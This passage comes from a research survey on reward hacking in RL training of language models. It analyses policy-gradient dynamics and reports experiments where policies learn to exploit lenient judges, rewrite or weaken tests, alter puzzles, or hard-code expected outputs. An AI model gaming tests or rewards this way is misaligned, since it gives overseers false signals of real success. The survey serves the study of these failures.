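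Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that natural gradient can't be used as a remedy for language models, because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the matrix has 64 billion billion entries. Li and colleagues describe natural gradient as the method underlying PPO, but PPO only approximates it and still learns from sampled responses.

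Sampling can also stall training. With 256 responses to this prompt at each step, position 6 appears about once in 3,900 steps. In all the other steps, every response scores 5, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't change. When position 6 appears, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about 16, compared with 4 without the division, so a single batch can change the policy a lot. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that a tabular policy still converges when it learns from samples. It also gives cases where the wait is inversely proportional to the best response's starting probability.

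### When a rare exploit matters

Whether the wait affects the outcome depends on the KL penalty. The tilted policy multiplies the odds of position 6 by exp(4/β):

| β | Probability of position 6 under the tilted policy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.29 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% |

The switch comes at β = 4/13.8, or about 0.29, which is one divided by the 3.5 units of time that natural gradient takes. The two match because natural gradient without a penalty passes through the tilted policies in order, reaching the one for β at time 1/β.

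At β = 1, a run that never leaves position 2 is already almost exactly at its optimum. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy almost always gives position 6, but plain softmax gradient still needs slightly over 125,000 units to get halfway there. A run that stops before then misses the optimum by almost the whole distance between the two responses. With the gold scores of the original example, its gold score is about 6 points lower than at the optimum in case one and about 10 points higher in case two, just as it would be with a local optimum.

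But the protection in case two weakens as training goes on, and it would weaken faster with a larger batch or a starting policy that produces the exploit more often. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this protection for policies whose logits are linear in a set of features. If a reward model is wrong only about responses that are improbable at the start, training on it produces nearly the same policy as training on the gold reward, even with exact gradients. However, the maximum starting probability that the proof allows shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is useful only for short runs.

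### Common responses that attract probability

Training can also make the best response less likely if it is rare and a common response scores above average. Suppose the policy gives position 6 1% of the time, position 2 60% of the time, and position 8, which scores 1, the remaining 39%. The average score is 3.48. Position 6, the best response, is much further above the average than position 2, but the slope for each logit is this difference multiplied by the response's probability. The logit of position 6 therefore rises by 0.06 per unit of time, while the logit of position 2 rises by 0.91. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, the probability of position 6 starts to fall, at a rate of about 12% per unit of time.

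This mechanism underlies the stalling theorem of Shang and colleagues. When a common mediocre response scores above the starting average, the time to reach the best response grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), where p is the best response's starting probability. When the reward model gives the mediocre response a low score, the time grows no faster than 1/p. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring constant factors, it is about three when p is one in a million.

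The effect also appears in a real language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that impose two constraints, for example that the response must start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only if both were. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could learn the easy one and never the other under the half-point reward, but it learned both under the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both constraints quickly with half-points but failed with the stricter reward.

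Other researchers describe the same behaviour as getting trapped. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a policy 100 possible actions and started it on a peak with a reward of 0.6, when the highest peak had a reward of 1.0. Standard policy gradient levelled off at 0.6, which they call a local optimum. When they replaced the average reward with an objective that gives extra weight to high rewards, the policy reached 1.0, provided the weight was large enough.

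Jiang and colleagues' chart shows the actions in a row, with two hills and a valley. If each action has its own logit, as in their theoretical analysis, shuffling the actions would remove the hills without changing the learning curve. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem implies that exact gradients would eventually reach 1.0 without any change to the objective. Jiang and colleagues found a long plateau, and their remedy works by making a rare high reward count for more. In sampled training, it can't help with a response that never appears in a batch.

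*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another plateau, in an agent trained to answer questions by searching and rewarded only for a correct final answer. Its performance rose, levelled off at around step 2,000, and stayed below that of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. The paper attributes the plateau to training having exhausted the abilities the model already had, and describes the gradient as "starving". That explanation fits this section's view, but a local optimum would have produced the same curve.

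### Reward models that hardly separate responses

A policy can also stall when good responses are common, if the reward model gives all its usual responses nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount, proxy or gold, grows at least in proportion to

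(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

When the variance is low, the gradient and its higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but unlike the convergence theorems, it covers any network that generates text token by token through a softmax.

The lower bound on training time is low. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 guarantees only a tenfold slowdown. In the example with the rare top score, the variance is 16 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound is about 40 units, ignoring constants, while the true time is 125,000 units.

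A policy can learn slowly even from an accurate reward model, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a reward model that scores three responses 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 may rank them perfectly, yet the policy may improve very slowly. Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B as the policy and a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold reward. The proxies differed in how many comparisons were between the policy's own responses, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward kept the gold reward's ranking but squeezed its scores together. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

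| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), a proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. There were only half a dozen reward models, and one was built to be accurate and flat, so these figures show that accuracy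 is not enough but don't measure how much it matters in general.

The proxies lost their lead with longer training. The gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy than under the gold reward, and it could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy. In a second experiment, which used public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly.

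A flat reward model slows the policy's progress towards both good responses and exploits, while a steep, inaccurate one speeds up both. Early stopping can therefore make a poor reward model look effective. Nobody can yet reliably predict the outcome of training from measurements such as a reward model's steepness and accuracy. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy scores that ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. These scores usually correlated better with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

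### Why theory about fixed losses doesn't settle the matter

A language model has far fewer weights than possible responses, so it can't adjust each response's logit separately, and every update changes the probabilities of many responses together. Research on training deep networks in general is fairly reassuring, and one might hope that it applies here.

At a local minimum of a loss, the surface must curve upwards in every direction. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, about one stationary point in 10³⁰ would be a minimum, and nearly all the rest would be saddles. Real curvatures aren't independent, so this common heuristic is only a reason to expect many saddles. Networks with many more weights than training examples can also often fit the examples perfectly, and their good solutions tend to form connected regions instead of isolated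 minima. Saddles can still slow gradient descent. Li and colleagues cite work in which it takes exponentially long on other nonconvex problems, though it eventually converges.

These results concern a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, where every example contributes to the gradient whether or not the network gets it right. Suppose the policy were given the response at position 6 and trained to imitate it by maximising log p. The logit of position 6 would then rise at the rate 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the response is rare. Half the probability would move to position 6 in about 7.4 units of time, compared with 125,000 under policy gradient from the same starting policy. Policy gradient is slower because it can learn from the response only when the policy produces it, whereas imitation trains on it at every step.

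*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) studies how the loss surface around the current weights changes during pre-training, in order to choose better training settings. Its findings may not transfer to policy training, because the text used in pre-training doesn't depend on the model's own output.

Sampling can also make a policy drift where the objective is flat. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes this in diffusion language models, which can produce the same text by several different paths. The reward depends only on the final text, so the gradient does not keep the paths in balance. If one path happens to be sampled more often early on, it gets more positive updates, which make it more likely to be sampled again. The policy can end up using only that path, even though the objective has no peak there.

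In a landscape result about policy training itself, *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves that for tabular policies, and for some very wide networks, the policies that earn at least a given reward form a connected set. Any policy can therefore be changed continuously into any other without the reward falling below the lower of the two policies' rewards. This rules out isolated peaks below the maximum, because every path off such a peak would lower the reward. It doesn't rule out every suboptimal stationary point, and the "Jacob Zuma" policy is an example of a flat one. If that policy never starts with "Cyril", one can change what would follow "Cyril" without affecting the reward, and then move to the right answer with the reward rising throughout. But the gradient at the starting point doesn't indicate the first change, because that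 change has no effect on the reward.

The small Boat Race networks that went from laps to looping at nearly constant reward are consistent with this. But the theorem requires the network's first layer to be at least twice as wide as the number of states. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000, a single prompt already has 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, so no real model is nearly wide enough.

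### Local optima that come from shared weights

Once responses share weights, the argument that there is nowhere to get stuck no longer holds. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, give an example with four responses and only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

| Response | Reward | Logit in the example with a trap | Logit in the example without one |
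| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | −2b | −2b |
| 2 | 8 | b | −a |
| 3 | 7 | −a | b |
| 4 | 6 | 2a | 2a |

In the example with a trap, a policy that starts at a = 3 and b = 3 initially gives response 4 about 95% of the time and response 2 most of the rest. Gradient ascent moves it to response 2, which has a reward of 8, and it stays there. Response 1 is more likely than response 2 only when b is negative, so every path from response 2 to response 1 passes through b = 0, where the average reward is never above about 7.7. The reward would have to fall before the policy could reach response 1, so training for longer doesn't help. In the other example, gradient ascent with a suitable learning rate reaches the reward of 9 from any starting point.

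Both examples have the same rewards. The trap comes from how the policy's weights link the responses, so one can't find it by inspecting the reward model.

Lin and colleagues find that convergence can be guaranteed only if some setting of the weights puts the logits in the same order as the rewards. No setting does this in the trap. Putting response 1 above response 2 requires a negative b, and putting response 3 above response 4 requires a negative a, but when both are negative, response 3 has a higher logit than response 2. Meeting the requirement isn't always enough. In another of their examples, the logits can reproduce the rewards exactly, but training still fails from some starting points.

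Worse cases can be constructed in theory. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) shows that with shared weights the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of possible actions, even for a single prompt with fixed rewards. This result applies to learning from logged data, where examples are reweighted to correct for how often each action appears in the log. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) credits an earlier result of this kind to Chen and colleagues. These cases were chosen to be bad, and they don't show how many local maxima a trained language model has.

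Shared weights can also make rare responses easier to reach. According to Shang and colleagues, an update to one response raises the logit of another if their features point in similar directions and lowers it if they point in opposite ones. Training on a mediocre response can thus help the policy reach the best one or prevent it from getting there. The same applies to exploits. Suppose a reward model overrates length and the policy writes answers of between 100 and 200 words. The longer ones score higher, and the updates that favour them may also raise the probability of a 600-word answer that has never appeared in a batch. The policy can therefore reach this kind of exploit much sooner than its starting probability suggests. These updates don't have the same effect on an exploit that has little in common with ordinary answers, such as a string of gibberish.

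## Whether training stops at the first exploit it finds

The three views lead to different predictions about a policy that has learned one exploit when the reward model scores another higher. If policy training works like a local solver, the policy should stay with the first exploit, whether staying does harm or prevents it. If training stalls only for lack of samples, the policy should switch to the higher-scoring exploit once it produces that exploit often enough to learn from it.

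Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, provide the most direct evidence so far. Before training began, they measured how often each exploit would earn a reward. They then recorded which exploit the policy learned first and whether the policy kept it.

### Which exploit comes first

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward came from a judge, another language model that compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. The judge was therefore a reward model with only two scores. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, supplied the gold reward.

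Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone symbol or a bare assertion of correctness. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind with seven judges. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it should earn per training step at the start:

exposure = 256 × (share of the policy's responses that show the pattern) × (rate at which the judge accepts it),

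where 256 is the number of responses in a step. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

The policy almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 of about 175,000 sampled responses), so Lyu and colleagues taught it the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern the judge readily accepted was common in some runs and rare in others.

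Twelve of the 36 main runs ended in exploitation. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest starting share in only 2. Acceptance rate alone was still a good predictor of which patterns would be exploited. A randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher acceptance rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time, and higher exposure 97% of the time. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and more accurate on ordinary answers, yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

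The time to the first exploit was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted formula is

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03,

which gives step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. Without the fine-tuning, all 14 patterns together would have had an exposure below 0.03, even with a judge that accepted every one. Stretching the formula that far gives an onset after about 10,000 steps, and the runs lasted 300. The three runs that started without seeded patterns showed no exploitation, as one would expect if the exploits were merely rare.

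Exploitation also required hard problems. The policy had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. None of the runs on easy problems ended in exploitation, although some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. Because GRPO's advantages are relative to the group, an exploit gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's average response. If the judge accepts a fraction a of the responses that show a pattern, and a fraction m of the group as a whole, the pattern's expected advantage is roughly

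(a − m) / √(m(1 − m)).

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. An exploit that is accepted 61% of the time therefore does much better than the average response on hard problems, but no better on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

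### What the policy did next

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which exposure favoured one pattern and either acceptance or starting share favoured the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the first exploit was the pattern that exposure favoured. The other pattern is labelled "rival" in the table.

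| Judge and run | Acceptance of first exploit | Acceptance of rival | Rival's starting share | First exploit takes off | Rival takes off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first pair, run 1 | 61% | 90% | 0.59% | step 60 | not by step 300 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first pair, run 2 | 61% | 90% | 0.39% | step 50 | step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, run 1 | 69% | 86% | 0.66% | step 40 | step 50 |
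| Qwen2.5-7B, run 2 | 69% | 86% | 0.56% | step 40 | step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, second pair, run 1 | 90% | 30% | 1.87% | step 60 | not by step 300 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, second pair, run 2 | 90% | 30% | 2.02% | step 50 | not by step 300 |

In the first four runs, the judge accepted the rival more often than the first exploit. In three of them, the rival began to rise sharply 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first exploit by step 300. In the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the rival, and the first exploit remained. In the last two runs, the judge accepted the first exploit more often than the rival, so the policy had no better exploit to switch to.

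The advantage formula explains why one exploit can replace another only if the judge accepts it more often. In the first pair, the judge initially accepts about 22% of all responses. The first exploit then has an expected advantage of 0.94 and the rival 1.64, so both become more common. The first spreads faster because the policy produces it several times as often. Once the first exploit fills most groups, the group average is close to 61%. The first exploit's advantage falls to about zero, while the rival's is still 0.59. A pattern that the judge accepted only half the time would now become less common.

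The rival can also disappear as the first exploit spreads. If the first exploit grows to 90% of responses and the rest shrink in proportion, a rival that began at 0.4% falls to 0.04%. At 256 responses per step, it then appears about once every ten steps instead of once per step. A few early rewards can prevent this decline, and a few early rejections can speed it up. Chance probably determined the outcome of the first pair of runs, because the rival that disappeared had started out more common than the one that took over.

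Takeovers were less reliable overall than three out of four. In six of the 12 main runs with exploitation, the judge accepted some other pattern more often than the first exploit, but a second pattern took off in only two of those six. Lyu and colleagues also repeated four main runs with one pattern blocked by rule. In all four, the judge accepted some unblocked pattern more often than the new first exploit, and a second pattern took off in one. Altogether, the judge accepted another pattern more often than the first exploit in 14 runs, and a second exploit took off within 300 steps in six of them.

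### What this means for the three views

The takeovers support the third view. A policy that mostly wrote one fixed text switched to a very different one without having to pass through anything in between. In those runs, the first exploit was not a local optimum of the policy surface, because the policy could steadily raise its reward by shifting probability to the rival text. The run that kept its first exploit also fits the third view, since the rival had disappeared from its samples. The gridworld models that settled on their first rewarding routine may also have had no rival routines left in their samples.

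However, more than half of the 14 runs had found only their first exploit by step 300. A developer who stopped training then would have seen what the first two views predict.

The experiment gives little support to the claim that staying with the first exploit limits the harm. All 14 patterns are worthless answers, so when one takes over, the proxy reward rises and the gold reward stays where it was. The experiment gives more support to the claim that staying with the first exploit adds to the harm, because correct answers would have earned more than any of these exploits. The Qwen2.5-Math judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.967, which is the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, so it must have accepted at least 93% of correct ones. The highest acceptance rate for an exploit in the two-pattern runs was 90%. A perfect optimiser would therefore have solved the problems,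 if a model of this size can learn to. The model initially solved only about 17% of the hard ones, and nobody knows how much 300 steps of training without exploits would have raised that.

Lyu and colleagues point out that seeding exploits doesn't reproduce how they arise naturally, and that a larger policy may find patterns their detectors miss. The lack of a KL penalty also matters, because a penalty could keep a rival exploit from disappearing.

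Pass/fail rewards also cap a policy's score, so no response can beat an exploit that the judge always accepts. A learned reward model with open-ended scores may always have a higher-scoring exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used graded scores. They added half a point to a judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation tended to start later when the feature was less common among good responses than among bad ones early in training. They suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two settings. Each run had only one planted flaw, so the experiment can't show one exploit replacing another, but exploitation began after step 300 in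 three of the six settings.

### When the exploit and the right answer earn the same reward

A takeover depends on a difference in reward, but automatic checks often give different kinds of response the same reward. For example, a correct program and a program that tricks the tests both pass. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on such checks, still concentrates on one kind of response. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) traces this to the optimisation dynamics, since that kind earns no more than the others. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same result for a simplified GRPO. Among kinds of response with equal rewards, the one that is most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability.

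Whether an exploit beats correct answers then depends on how varied the correct answers are. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the condition under which exploits grow as a share of accepted responses. It depends on the sum of two terms. The first is never negative and increases with the exploits' current share, so exploitation can reinforce itself. The second can have either sign, and is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. The condition can stop holding as the policy changes, so exploits that are growing at one moment won't necessarily take over.

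For a tabular policy with one exploit and k equally likely correct responses, the condition becomes simple. The exploit gains on the correct responses if its share of accepted responses is above

1/(k + 1).

With one correct response, the exploit needs a starting probability above 50%. With 100 correct responses, it needs only about 1%, because each correct response competes with it separately. An exploit that always uses the same text therefore has an advantage over solutions that can be worded in many ways.

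Real solutions share words and methods, so reinforcing one also makes similar ones more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that under GRPO and two of its variants, probability moves faster between strategies than between responses that use the same strategy. If so, k should count strategies rather than wordings. With four equally common correct strategies, the exploit would need a starting share above 20%.

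This matters for separating the harm done by the optimiser from the harm done by the proxy. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the exploit keeps its original share of accepted responses. Suppose 2% of accepted responses are one exploit and the rest are spread evenly over 100 correct ones. Under the tilted policy, 98% of accepted responses stay correct. Policy gradient without a penalty ends with only the exploit. The solver effect is large and harmful, even though there is no local optimum and no higher-scoring response for a better search to find. If the exploit had started below 1%, the same training would have removed it.

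### Different starting points, different exploits

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the starting policy can determine the outcome. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle as given, by weakening the test, or by changing the puzzle into one it can solve. The gold reward measures whether it solved the original puzzle.

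Of eight open-weight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. But when models were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, several that had been honest began to cheat within 100 steps of GRPO. These were all the solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2% of them were cheats.

Two of the cheating models settled on different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, cheated on 96% of puzzles, almost always by weakening the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not seen them, cheated on 61%, always by changing the target. The models differ in both size and training history, so the comparison can't show which determined the choice of exploit. Either exploit earns full reward when it succeeds, so neither model was necessarily stuck below a higher-scoring response.

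A cleaner comparison uses only the 7-billion-parameter model. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from its fine-tuning data and repeated the GRPO training with the same reward and optimiser, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Whether the model learned to solve the puzzles or to cheat therefore depended on about one in 80 fine-tuning examples.

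They also varied the proportion of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. If rarity only delays cheating, a policy that starts with fewer cheats should reach the same level later. Llama-3.2-3B did so, and ended up cheating about 80% of the time whether the proportion was 5%, 10% or 20%. Qwen2.5-3B instead levelled off at about 19% with a proportion of 5%, but reached 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%. The 19% level may be a very long plateau or a different final level, and longer runs would be needed to tell.

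### Leaving an exploit and coming back

A policy may also stop using an exploit because it earns too little reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems. The models were able to overwrite the tests, though nothing suggested that they do so. Training went through the same three phases in all five runs of each model.

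For the first ten steps or so, the models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests were real ones that their own programs failed. They then mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success, so a check at step 20 would have suggested that training had ended the behaviour. After about step 25 they began rewriting the tests again, this time so that any program would pass. By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

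Wu and Tang think the return of cheating depends on how scarce honest rewards are. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems and never went back to cheating on them, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and both models went back to cheating sooner when the limit was lower. GRPO's normalisation helps explain this. A lone success among 16 responses has an advantage of 3.9, while each success has an advantage of 1 when half of the responses succeed, so an occasional successful cheat has much more influence when honest attempts fail.

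They suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like during the honest phase. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the policy never completely stopped rewriting tests and eventually wrote a version that worked. In either case, the retreat from rewriting tests was not stable.

Deliberately closing off an exploit has a similar effect. In the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern by rule, the policy always learned another, and blocking the original first exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do well under simulated regulations and added a new rule each time it found a loophole. In 32 settings based on real regulations, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed. The reward also favoured strategies that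 beat the previous best, which pushed the model to keep searching. The result shows that a policy can find further exploits when the old ones stop earning reward, but not whether it would look for them otherwise.

### Forecasting when exploitation takes over

If exploitation spreads mainly through sampling and reinforcement, we should be able to forecast it without knowing anything about the shape of the reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva tried this in *SimHack* (2026) with 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, covering 33 combinations of model, learning rate, problem order and other settings. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated.

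Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the policy solves it, cheats, or does neither. It draws simulated responses from these probabilities, then adjusts them according to which responses earned rewards, both on that problem and on others. They fitted the size of these adjustments to ten real training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used the simulator to forecast a model with 4 billion under eight settings not used in the fitting.

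The simulator's forecast of the median onset of cheating was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same setting were off by 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between runs. In one setting both errors were zero, probably because cheating never reached 50%, in which case the scoring counts the final step as the onset. Without that setting, the errors are about 13% and 27%, so the simulator is still clearly more accurate.

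The starting rate of cheating alone did not predict onset, and policies that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach 50%. This is compatible with the success of exposure, because exposure compares patterns within the same run and includes how often each one earns a reward, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different models and training settings. Drawing more responses per problem made onset earlier, as expected for a rare exploit. Starting with the easy problems also made onset earlier than many other orders did, perhaps because it groups the hard problems, where honest rewards are scarce, at the end.

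A simulator with no peaks or valleys can thus predict fairly well when cheating takes over, which favours the third view's account of how exploitation starts. The simulator can't test what happens afterwards, because it puts all cheating into a single category and so wouldn't show a switch from one exploit to another.

The real runs contain a hint of such a switch. In one of the two environments, the prompt displayed a few of the tests. Faulty programs that passed only those tests were fairly common. Programs that simply stored the expected outputs were much rarer, yet they came to dominate. Storing the outputs works on any problem that displays them, whereas a faulty program passes by luck on a particular problem. Each success at storing outputs therefore probably made the same trick more likely on other problems.

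## Whether a stronger optimiser of the same reward model does more harm

The experiments on first exploits all used gradient-based training, so they can't show what a better optimiser would have done with the same reward. Testing that requires keeping the reward model fixed and changing the optimiser. A stronger optimiser should produce better responses if local optima add to the harm, and worse ones if they limit it. If progress in training depends mostly on when rare responses are sampled, the outcome should depend on what the policy already produces and how long training lasts.

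The solver effect concerns only search within a fixed KL budget, but in most published comparisons the stronger optimiser also moves further from the reference policy.

### Best-of-n over-optimises without getting stuck

Gao and colleagues ran the original experiment with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, each trained on 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n.

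Best-of-n can't get stuck in a local optimum, but its gold reward still rose, peaked and fell as n grew. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require local optima, though they might still add to it or limit it under other optimisers.

Gold reward followed a different curve under each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the fitted curves are

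best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger β makes gold reward start falling sooner, and β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. For example, if best-of-n peaked at 100 draws, gold reward would return to its starting level at about 5 million draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

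These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers:

| Draws | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
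| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n drew the right answer within the first ten samples, but then replaced it with answers that the proxy overrated. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scores the pothole answer higher than the sponge answer.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold that depends on the reward model's error. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with n while the proxy reward kept rising. They also tested a more cautious way of choosing among the samples, using the same reward model. This method penalises the average, over the policy's responses, of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the factor by which the policy has made each response more likely. Raising a response's probability from one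 in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL but increases this average from 1 to about 101. Under the cautious method, the proxy reward levelled off as n grew and accuracy didn't fall. Here a penalty, rather than a local optimum, protected accuracy by stopping optimisation short of the proxy's maximum.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports the reverse experiment, keeping best-of-n and changing the proxy. The researchers fitted five reward models to the same data with different random seeds and gave each response the lowest of its five scores. With this proxy, gold reward didn't fall within 12,500 draws, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. So the same optimiser can over-optimise one proxy and not another, as we would expect if the proxy's errors caused the decline.

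### Why KL is a poor common scale

At equal KL, reinforcement learning improves gold reward more slowly than best-of-n and also over-optimises more slowly. KL measures how far a policy has moved, and much of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward, so these slower rates may not mean that reinforcement learning is a weaker and safer optimiser.

Suppose a text has 50 places where the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and training makes the policy always use the same one. The KL divergence rises by 35 nats, but the text's quality and score may not change. Conversely, a rare exploit can add a lot of proxy reward while raising KL very little. Gao and colleagues make the same general point and conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

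The methods also accumulate KL at different rates. In best-of-n, KL grows with the logarithm of n, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the method as effectively KL-regularised unless n grows exponentially. In PPO without a penalty, each update starts from the previous update's policy, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the ensemble experiments, best-of-n with 12,500 draws reached a KL of 8.4 nats, while PPO runs reached about 150. Best-of-n would need more than 10⁶⁵ draws to reach 150 nats.

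Gao and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal proxy reward, where the two gold reward curves were much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so more of its early gains came from the proxy's errors. But it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

We would expect the early gap if gradient training picked up easy exploits first, and the higher peak shows that it didn't stay limited to them. However, best-of-n can only choose among complete responses from the reference policy, whereas reinforcement learning can combine good features into responses that the reference policy would hardly ever write. This difference could explain the higher peak even if both methods were equally good at escaping local optima.

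### Better search within the same budget

Gao and colleagues' experiment with KL penalties comes closer to measuring the solver effect. They repeated PPO with penalties of different sizes and compared the policies at equal KL. Runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward at a given KL, which means the search was better within the same KL budget, but their gold reward was the same. Like early stopping, the penalty determined how far a run went along the gold curve without changing the curve.

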